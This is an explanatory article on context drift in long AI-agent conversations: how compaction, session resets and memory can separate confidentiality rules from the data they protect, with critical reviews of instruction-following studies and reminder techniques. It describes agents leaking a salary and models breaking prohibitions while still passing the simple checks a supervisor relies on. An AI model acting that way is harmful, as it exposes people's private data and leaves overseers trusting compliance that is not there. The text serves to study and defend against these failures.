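# Long-conversation guardrails and session limits for AI agents, and how context drift can carry sensitive data across turns

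## Where an agent keeps its rules and its data

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on someone's behalf, such as by opening files, searching a mailbox, sending messages or running programs. During a long task, people give the agent rules, and the agent reads data, some of it confidential. The rules and data usually arrive at different times and end up in different places, so one can outlast the other. If the model stops following a rule, or the rule drops out of the text the model reads, while the agent can still access the data that the rule protected, the agent can disclose that data even without an attacker.

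In an invented example, the head of personnel tells an office assistant at turn 2 not to disclose anyone's salary. (A turn is one message to the model and the model's reply.) At turn 4 she asks for help with next year's budget, and the assistant opens a spreadsheet that lists what everyone earns. The work moves on to travel bookings, a job advert and a seating plan. At turn 30 someone asks what Dana in accounts is paid. The instruction from turn 2 is a standing rule, meaning that it should hold for the whole conversation. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the software did with the rule and the spreadsheet in the intervening turns.

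### A model that starts afresh at every call

The language model inside the assistant keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless" by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each request. At turn 30, the software sends the first 29 turns again with the new question, and the model reads the salary rule for at least the twenty-ninth time. Because the history is just text, a developer can write some of the assistant's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

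OpenAI also treats each request as independent, but it offers to store the conversation on its servers and add the earlier messages itself, so the developer can send an identifier instead of the history. This saves some programming, but the model still has to process all the earlier messages, and OpenAI bills for those tokens with each request.

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can read at once when it produces a reply. The reply has to fit inside the window too. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens, which Anthropic says is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

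Thirty turns of office chat would not come close to filling that, but files might. In the example coding session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the user's opening request takes 45 tokens and the first file the agent opens takes 2,400. Similarly, the salary rule would probably be one short sentence, while the spreadsheet would contain pages of figures.

When a conversation approaches the limit, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older parts with a shorter summary so that the rest fits. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason to do this, which is that the quality of replies falls as a conversation grows. The developer's application can request a summary at any point, or the provider's system can write one automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Developers can keep the last few turns word for word, and they can replace the standard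 summarising instructions with their own if the summary drops something that a later turn needs.

A session is the stretch of conversation whose history the software sends back to the model as one thread. A new session starts with an empty thread. Persistent memory carries over between sessions and consists of notes about a user or a task that the software stores outside the session and loads into later ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bigger context window can't replace persistent memory, because nothing in the window passes to future sessions by itself.

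### Places for a rule

Some rules are already in the model. Training can give it a general caution about private details, which is then present in every session. But that training did not cover this company's pay policy, and the head of personnel cannot edit what the model learned.

The operator, here the company that set up the assistant, can write instructions in the system prompt, which the software places at the start of the context, ahead of the user's messages. On recent Claude models, the operator can also insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original prompt. The head of personnel instead typed her rule into the chat, as most people would, so it became one user message among many.

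A rule can also be stored in an agent's memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has two kinds of memory: instruction files written by people, called CLAUDE.md, and notes the agent writes for itself, including notes on users' corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's own notes are loaded. If a rule is in a document, such as a staff handbook, the agent sees it only when it opens that document. Claude Code does something similar by design, loading some rules only when the agent works with a matching file.

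Storing a rule in any of these places does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration". For an action that must never happen, it recommends a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point and can block the action regardless of the model's output. A hook in the office assistant might search outgoing messages for figures from the pay table. Compaction cannot remove the hook because it runs as code outside the conversation.

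### Places for the data

The spreadsheet enters the conversation as tool output, the text a tool returns to the agent. From then on it is part of the history, and the software resends it at every turn. If the assistant mentions a figure in a reply, the history holds that figure twice. A summary or a memory note ("budget assumes Dana moves to grade 7") may also repeat some of the spreadsheet's data.

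Copies can also build up outside the text that the model reads. OpenAI's stored conversations hold tool outputs as well as messages. Providers also cache the results of processing a stretch of text so that the system doesn't have to process the same text again. The original file is still on the company's drive, and as long as the assistant has permission to open it, it can read the salaries even after the conversation is cleared.

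*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions and login credentials as stored state, alongside memories and lists of unfinished tasks. The survey contrasts agents that reset after each task with agents whose later behaviour depends on what they stored earlier. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can judge its safety one task at a time by checking whether the prompt is clean and whether the agent has authority for each tool it calls. That check is too narrow once stored state can shape or authorise the next action.

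### What is left after compaction, a reset or a deletion

Products differ in the details, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Where the rule or data is | After compaction | In a new session | After deletion of the old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| System prompt | Unchanged | The software sends it again | Unchanged |
| Message typed in the chat | Only what the summary repeats, unless the turn is recent | Absent | Gone, apart from copies elsewhere |
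| Document or table read by a tool | Full text gone, fragments possible | Absent until the agent opens the file again | Source file remains |
| Summary | Becomes the start of the history | Absent | Gone, apart from copies elsewhere |
| Memory note or instruction file | Usually loaded again | Usually loaded again | Remains until someone deletes it |
| Server storage and caches | Remain until they expire | Remain until they expire | Depends on the provider |

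The row for typed messages matters most for the salary rule. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and intent, the main technical ideas, the files the agent examined with important excerpts, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and the current work. A prohibition could count as part of the user's intent, but the list has no separate item for prohibitions. By turn 30, an instruction from turn 2 about salaries has little to do with the seating plan, so the summary could leave it out.

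According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads up to five files right after a compaction, choosing the most recently modified of those it had read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only a reference to the file's location. An office assistant built the same way could reload a short pay table updated that morning word for word, but it would retain a rule typed into the conversation only if the summary included it.

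Other software moves data into memory before compacting the conversation. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts by default when the conversation fills 90 percent of the context window. If the model has a memory tool, the default settings in UK AISI's *Compaction* also warn it to save content there first. This is sensible for getting work done, and it protects a rule if the model saves it, but the model may just as easily save the salaries.

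Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective method, in which a developer sets rules to clear old tool results from the history without summarizing it. This would remove the spreadsheet but keep the instruction from turn 2, which is better for confidentiality than losing the instruction first. Any figure the assistant had already repeated in a reply would stay.

Something like a session reset can also happen in the middle of a session. Claude Code sometimes hands part of a job to a subagent, a second instance with its own context window. The subagent can open files, but it starts without the conversation history. If the office assistant used a subagent to check the budget, the subagent would have the salary rule only if the assistant had included it in the assignment or the company kept it in an instruction file that the subagent loads.

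Deletion is the least consistent of the three. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the agent's memory files until the user or the agent removes them. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, though developers can turn off this storage. Items that belong to a conversation object have no 30-day limit. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores conversation threads on its side for much less time. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Ding and colleagues add that derived copies, such as summaries or notes, can survive after someone deletes the original record.

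### Four ways the salary gets out

Suppose the assistant answers the question at turn 30 with Dana's salary. The cause isn't clear from the reply alone, but the request sent to the model provides more evidence because it contains the text the model had to work from.

If turn 2 is still in the request word for word, then the rule was present and the model did not follow it, so a larger context window would not have helped. Researchers call a growing departure from standing rules or an assigned role, as a conversation lengthens, drift. A single breach does not establish drift, since the model might have broken the same rule at turn 5. Showing drift requires asking the same question early and late in the conversation and comparing the answers.

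The request might instead open with a summary that keeps the budget, the pay table and Dana's grade but leaves out the instruction. Summaries do lose rules in practice. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code treats this as ordinary, explaining that an instruction that disappeared after compaction was either "given only in conversation" or came from a file that has not loaded again. Training the model to follow instructions more faithfully would do little here, because the instruction is no longer in the text it reads and the software has to put it back.

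An assistant can give an acceptable answer to the wrong audience. The head of personnel may well be entitled to ask for Dana's salary in private, but a colleague who writes to the same assistant in a group channel is not. If the software is configured to treat the channel as one session, the history already contains the head of personnel's spreadsheet when the colleague asks his question. Memory can also carry the data into later sessions, such as one a month later in which the assistant drafts the staff newsletter.

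The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, developed in her work on public surveillance, fits this case best. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which information moves, rather than to a single line between public and private. Norms of appropriateness govern which information belongs in a setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on and to whom. Breaking either kind violates contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about salary or investments, and does the opposite with a financial adviser; a friend who hears something personal may still be wrong to repeat it. Nissenbaum's later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by its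 sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. When the assistant gives Dana's pay to the head of personnel for the budget, all five are appropriate. Giving the same figure to the colleague in the group channel is a breach because the recipient has changed.

The colleague can also learn the salary from an assistant that never states it. Suppose he asks for the average pay of the five people in accounts, and the assistant replies 52,000. He then asks for the average without Dana, and it replies 50,000. The five salaries total 260,000 (5 × 52,000) and the other four total 200,000 (4 × 50,000), so Dana earns 60,000. Read literally, the rule from turn 2 allows both replies, because an average is not a person's salary. A hook that searched outgoing messages for figures from the pay table could also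 miss them, because neither average has to appear in the table.

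## A debugging task in which a prohibition faded: the 12-model experiment

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models from eight companies for drift by making the same request at different points in a simulated debugging job. The paper's main claim is that models become less likely to obey prohibitions (rules against producing something) as a conversation gets longer, but continue to obey requirements (rules to produce something).

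The claim matters for confidentiality because "don't disclose anyone's salary" is a prohibition, while most of what a supervisor can easily check, such as a reference number in every reply, is a requirement. If Gamage is right, an agent could keep passing the easy checks after it has stopped following the confidentiality rule.

### The task and the rules

In each trial the model acted as assistant to a software team whose web application had lost its connection to a cache at 08:45. It could read files, run commands and search logs through fake tools that returned prepared text. At turn 2 the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its rules. The user asked for specific checks over the next few turns, and from turn 6 kept sending the same message, which told the model to continue and asked what to focus on next. The user asked instead for a detailed summary of the incident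 at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial. A program searched that reply for breaches of eight formatting rules, so the scores do not depend on anyone's judgement.

The paper describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but the system prompt in its appendix contains only the job description. The model saw the rules only in the file it opened at turn 2. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the contents of a file, so models might follow rules in a system prompt for longer than they followed these.

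Gamage ran the task in three versions, or arms. In the first, the model had only its three tools. In the second, the software also gave it descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that it did not need. A tool description tells the model what a tool does and which inputs it takes. The 20 descriptions added about 10,000 tokens, so the average context at turn 5 was 12,623 tokens, compared with 2,639 in the first arm. The third arm instead used 20 descriptions of monitoring probes, which were slightly longer but neutral in content, to test whether the subject of the extra text mattered or only its length. Gamage ran the third arm only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

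Most combinations of model, arm and depth had 30 trials. The paper's total of 4,416 trials matches the number in the first two arms, and the neutral padding arm adds another 360. Some of the models were no longer new in April 2026. The two from Anthropic dated from March 2024 and May 2025.

### Which rules faded

The main result comes from Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI, in the arm without added text. It obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 53% at turn 10, 37% at turn 13, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Every reply included the incident number that the policy required, so a supervisor who checked only for that number would have missed the violations.

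Gamage published per-rule results for four of the 12 models. The table gives the percentage of trials without added text in which each model obeyed each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Required: include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
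| Required: end with an "AUDIT-OK" marker | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Prohibited: bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| Prohibited: code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Prohibited: headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Prohibited: first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Prohibited: the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

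These results only weakly support the general claim about prohibitions. The falls in the prohibition rows total 200 percentage points, of which 117 come from the bullet-point rule and 47 from Mistral's code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions barely changed, apart from a modest fall for headers in Mistral. Gamage rated the bans on the first person and on bullet points as equally hard, yet Mistral obeyed the first-person ban in at least 97% of trials at every depth.

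The request itself is a likelier reason for the difference. People usually write incident summaries with bullet points and sometimes with code blocks, but seldom in the first person, so the request made the model much more likely to break one rule than another. The policy's rule to use numbered lists only and never bullet points also makes the comparison less clear, because it is both a requirement and a prohibition.

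Requirements did not always hold either. Qwen 3.5, from Alibaba, left out the closing marker in more than half of its replies at every depth. Nemotron, from Nvidia, included the incident number in only 37% of replies at turn 5 but in all of them at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, both with the added tool descriptions. Gamage could not explain this low failure rate, but it shows that the task is possible and that the scoring program does not produce failures by itself.

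The abstract attaches a p-value below 10⁻³³ to Mistral's decline, but that value comes from a test of whether prohibitions failed more often than requirements within each depth and arm. It could be just as small if the bullet-point rule had failed at the same high rate from turn 5 onwards. Gamage's regression tests whether compliance falls faster for prohibitions than for requirements, and it gives much weaker evidence for Mistral (p = 0.040). The p-value for Nemotron is far smaller, but Nemotron's compliance with requirements improved with depth, which widens the gap even if compliance with prohibitions doesn't fall.

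For the other eight models, the paper reports only the share of replies that broke at least one rule. Without added text, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1's share rose and fell without a clear trend. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so its compliance was poor but did not drift. These figures don't separate prohibitions from requirements, so the claim about prohibitions rests on three models.

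In studies of other tasks, by contrast, models followed prohibitions more reliably than some other instructions. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked models to plan research projects within fixed limits. They breached prohibitions in 2.5% of checks, the lowest rate for any type of constraint, and resource limits in 19.8%, the highest. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a second task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, but it fell by up to half for requirements about the end of the answer, the same kind of requirement as the marker Qwen omitted.

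None of the eight rules concerned secrecy. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly and because they do not overlap with safety training, and argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing the names of internal servers. Gamage says it is "untested" whether the two kinds of rule fade at the same rate. Training may already make a model cautious about passwords or salaries, which would help a secrecy rule last. But a colleague who asks what Dana earns is requesting the prohibited information directly, which puts more pressure on the rule than a request that merely suits bullet points.

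### Safe turn depth

Gamage proposes turning such results into a limit that an operator could use. The safe turn depth is the point at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the last tested depth above 50% and the first one below it. If compliance is c₁ at turn t₁ and c₂ at turn t₂, then:

safe turn depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.50) ÷ (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

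Mistral complied with the bullet-point rule in 53% of trials at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at 10 + (0.53 − 0.50) ÷ (0.53 − 0.37) × 3, or about 10.6 turns. The estimate is rough because there were only 30 trials at each depth. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, more than half of the range Gamage tested.

The term "safe turn depth" overstates the protection, because at that depth the model breaks the rule in half of its replies. An operator who wanted to protect salaries would need a much stricter compliance threshold than 50%. Mistral was already breaking the rule in more than a quarter of its replies at turn 5, and it would fall below a 90% threshold before the first depth tested.

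The safe turn depths published for Qwen and Nemotron also need care, because they don't match the paper's definition, which uses the arm with added tool descriptions. In that arm, Qwen's compliance was only 10% at turn 5, so it did not start above 50%. The 7.1 turns that Gamage reports for Qwen follow from the arm without added text, where compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% at turn 10. Nemotron's compliance was below 50% at every depth in the arm with added descriptions, but the paper lists its safe turn depth as more than 25, which an operator could easily read as the best result among the models that drifted.

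Gamage recommends repeating the rules, or ending the session, before the safe turn depth, though the experiment had no arm that tried either.

### Tokens or turns

A turn can be one line or a long log file, so Gamage also tested whether failure depended on the number of turns or the amount of text. In a regression over 4,004 observations, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), but the number of turns did not (p = 0.78). Gamage therefore suggests converting the safe number of turns into a token budget, which would be about 15,000 tokens for Mistral.

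Mistral's results don't fit a token-count explanation well. The added tool descriptions made its context about 10,000 tokens longer, but compliance with the bullet-point rule was the same in both arms at turn 10 (53%), turn 13 (37%) and turn 25 (20%). The safe turn depth is therefore 10.6 in both arms. If token count determined compliance, Mistral should have crossed 50% much sooner in the longer context. The added descriptions did lower compliance at turn 5, from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen.

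The neutral padding raises a similar doubt about the regression, because the effect it attributes to context length may partly come from content. Most of the variation in length at a given turn came from the cloud-tool descriptions. Averaged over all depths, these descriptions raised the share of replies with a breach by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral text of at least the same length accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Connecting an agent to 20 unneeded tools could therefore make it less likely to follow its rules even in a short session, and a token budget measured on one kind of text may not suit another.

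### Real users' rules over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from rules that real users had given chatbots. They extracted the rules from a public collection of about a million conversations and filtered them with language models acting as judges. They kept a rule if it made sense for most tasks, models did not already follow it by default, and the judges mostly agreed on whether a reply obeyed it. This left 1,446 rules about language, style, format and length, such as "Don't use any pronouns."

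The team then wrote 50 everyday questions for each of 200 imagined people and put them to 11 models, one question per turn. They varied how the rules arrived:

- one rule at the first turn, to follow throughout
- three rules at the first turn
- one rule that gave way to a new one every 5 or 10 turns
- one rule at first, with another added every 5 or 10 turns up to three
- a random mixture, with up to three rules added or replaced every few turns

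A reply counted as correct only if it obeyed every rule in force at that turn. Between the first turn and the fiftieth, average accuracy fell by 26% with a single rule, by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the rules were added over time. Part of the 63% drop occurred because those conversations started with one rule, which is easier to follow than three. But even with all three rules in force, models did worse when the rules had arrived one at a time than when they were given together.

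The average fall was 27% in the random mixture, the setting closest to how people use an assistant. (The abstract's figure of "more than 9%" for this setting matches the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.) This setting also gives the clearest evidence of drift. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest part, which in the single-rule setting could have included the rule itself. In the random mixture every rule in force was at most 15 turns old, so Canaverde and colleagues could largely rule out dropped rules as the cause of the fall.

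Replacing a rule brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than before. The replacement did not shorten the conversation, so whether a model follows an instruction depends on the instruction's age as well as the conversation's length.

A language model scored the replies. When tested on replies with known answers, it identified 98.8% of breaches but wrongly failed 11.5% of the replies that had obeyed the rule, so the reported accuracy levels are probably somewhat too low. That error should affect early and late turns alike, so the measured declines should be mostly unaffected. *SEQUOR* does not compare prohibitions with requirements, and its models had no tools or secret information. It does show that drift is not limited to bullet points in incident reports.

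### Why a rule weakens while it is still in the context

Simple forgetting seems an unlikely cause. In Kruthof's test, seven models revised a research plan over six turns. After each of the first five turns, they were asked in a copy of the conversation to restate the limits. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, but many of the plans broke those limits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of plans that broke limits despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With a stricter judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the breaches stretched a limit rather than ignoring it. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the plans revised under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

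Coding agents also sometimes break an instruction and later follow it again. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a standing instruction, though the decline was uneven. After first breaking the instruction, agents still followed it 55% of the time.

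Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which may well operate together.

#### Attention spread over more text

Each time a language model generates a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to every earlier token, and the weights in each head add up to 1. These weights determine how much each part of the text contributes to the next step. A longer text divides the same total among more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token rule would get 0.76% of it in a context of 2,639 tokens and 0.16% in one of 12,623. Real heads are selective, but added text can still draw weight away from the rule. Gamage favours this explanation for the bullet-point result, though the companies' interfaces did not expose the attention weights needed to check it.

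The idea goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts. One might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both models from 2023, drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level while the model was writing a reply. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, that share would have declined steadily, so the result already counted against the simplest version of the theory.

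Li and colleagues called the link between attention and drift a hypothesis, since they had observed only that the two occurred together. They also tried raising the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Raising the share made the model follow its prompt better but lowered its score on a general knowledge test.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t⁻⁰·⁶, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Xiang then increased the attention on the prompt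 by just enough to offset the effect of attention spreading evenly across the text. In the last layer of a small model, the decay exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence lasted much longer. An equally strong boost to other text lowered the exponent only to 0.53.

That is an intervention, not just a correlation, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than those in Gamage's test. The effect on behaviour was also less certain. With a system prompt to answer only in French, 78% of eight-turn conversations stayed entirely in French, rising to 84% and 91% at two boost strengths. Xiang had 32 conversations per condition and treats the rise as a trend. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor measure of how much a prompt still influences a model, which weakens the evidence from the older LLaMA measurements.

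#### Imitation of the model's own replies

A language model tends to match the style of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the last ten replies contained the incident number, the next one probably will too. Earlier replies reinforce a ban on bullet points less, because a reply without bullets doesn't show that they are banned. Once a reply does use bullets, the model has an example of the wrong behaviour to copy.

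Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of copying with arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn the models had to add a new word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though they scored only whether the latest addition was right. Accuracy also fell by turn 100 when the whole history was correct, so length had its own effect. Planted errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

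Something similar happens in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a Claude model to examine 150 of them and found that a model relied too heavily on its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. Most often, it kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to change it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaving the model's own messages out of the history recovered much of the accuracy lost over a conversation.

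Gamage accepts that copying may help requirements survive but doubts that it explains everything, because Nemotron and Mistral missed some required elements at early depths. However, Nemotron's later results suggest that copying is the explanation. Its use of the incident number rose from 37% to 100% as the conversation went on, as one would expect if each correct reply made the next more likely. Weaker attention to the policy file would have lowered the figure. The obvious test would be to give Mistral 24 turns of perfectly compliant replies and then ask for the summary. If it still used bullet points as often, copying could not be the cause. Gamage leaves this test to future work.

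#### Deference to recent messages

Developers train models to satisfy the person they are talking to, and the latest message is usually the best guide to what that person wants. In the last message of Gamage's task, the user asked for a clear and detailed summary, while the ban on bullet points was up to 23 turns old. Under the policy, no later instruction could override its rules, but the user never asked for bullet points, so no instruction openly conflicted with the ban.

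Kruthof can separate the effect of recent messages' content from that of their number. Some conversations pressed the model with requests such as "Make it more novel," while others were just as long but used only "Continue." Compliance was about a third of a point lower under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4. The conversations filled at most 6.3% of the context window, so length is a poor explanation. But the same messages affected GPT-5.4 far less than Llama, so deference could explain the results only if it varied a great deal between models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that slip out of an assigned role, says sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, may compound the problem.

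Imitation and deference can also conflict. A model that keeps its old style after the user asks for a new one is imitating its own replies instead of following the latest message. In *SEQUOR*, by contrast, accuracy recovered after a new rule replaced an old one. Canaverde and colleagues had excluded rules that models follow by default, so most of the earlier replies probably broke the new rule, and imitating them would have kept accuracy down. Evenly spread attention does not predict the recovery either, because the conversation was no shorter than before, though attention that favours recent text would. Deference predicts it most directly, since the new rule was in the user's latest message.

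## Repeating the rules during a conversation

Gamage recommended repeating the rules before a model stops following them, but did not test whether this works. A reminder is a standing rule that the software inserts again later in the conversation. It should help if drift happens because the model's attention is spread thin or because the model favors recent messages, since it puts a copy of the rule near where the model writes its reply. It does less to stop a model from copying its own earlier replies. Several research groups have measured how well reminders work since late 2025, but with rules about style, goals and personality rather than secrets.

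### Drift as a level

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, questioned the common assumption that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They compared a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and also had the original goal in front of it. At turn t, the test model gives each possible continuation y a probability q(y), and the reference model gives it a probability p(y). The drift measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

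Dₜ = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) ÷ p(y)), summed over every y

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the test model assigns high probability to text that the reference model rates as unlikely. Suppose GPT-4.1, the reference model, gives a refusal a 90% chance and Dana's salary a 10% chance, while the test model gives each 50%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51.

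The paper models the change from one turn to the next as follows:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

- Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, and Dₜ₊₁ is the divergence one turn later.
- gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change caused by the model's imperfect memory. It depends on how large the divergence already is.
- ηₜ is random variation that never exceeds a fixed size.
- δₜ is the effect of a reminder, and is zero if there is none.

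If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence settles at the level where its average change is zero, which Dongre and colleagues call an equilibrium.

To illustrate what this implies for reminders, suppose that g(D) = 2 − 0.4D, there is no random variation, and each reminder subtracts 1.

| Reminders | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 | Long run |
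|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| One, after turn 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| One after every turn | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

After a single reminder, the divergence falls for a few turns and then climbs back to its old level. Keeping it lower requires repeated reminders.

Dongre and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 7B, on two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns. It had to use three bullet points and a formal tone and stay within a word limit, while the user made conflicting requests such as "Add a personal anecdote." The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested model played the customer, with a fixed goal such as exchanging a keyboard.

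Without reminders, the divergence in the customer conversations stayed within a narrow range and sometimes fell slightly. This is evidence against runaway drift over a few turns. It does not show that drift rose and then settled, because the measure also counts differences in style between a small model and GPT-4.1, which are present from the first reply.

Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the immediate effect. The paper's text also mentions a reduction of up to 30% for the smaller Llama model. That matches a separate table whose divergence figures are about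 a fourteenth as large, but the paper doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

The evidence that reminders lower the equilibrium is weaker. To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line relating each change in divergence to the divergence just before it. They took a negative slope as a sign that something pulls the model back. But the slope would also be about −1 if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a constant average, and the slopes for the larger Llama model were −1.05 and −1.01. That model's estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The smaller model's fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but its slope with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope means every departure from the equilibrium grows by 44% at the next turn, so the divergence would never settle there.

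### Timing and wording

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) reports an experiment that separates an operator's choice of when to give a reminder from the choice of what to put in it. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. The experiment included 1,200 conversations, each with 28 messages (14 turns). After every fourth message, the same four models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the model was losing its assigned character.

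The researchers tried three kinds of reminder. The simplest was a pointer that began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt." The second repeated the whole description of the student. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those at the start of the conversation and wrote a few sentences about the behaviours that had faded. Fixed reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders came whenever the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value.

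| Reminder | Timing | Median number given | Average score, first → last | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Pointer | Fixed | 3 | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Pointer | Triggered | 5 | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered | 4 | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Triggered | 3 | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

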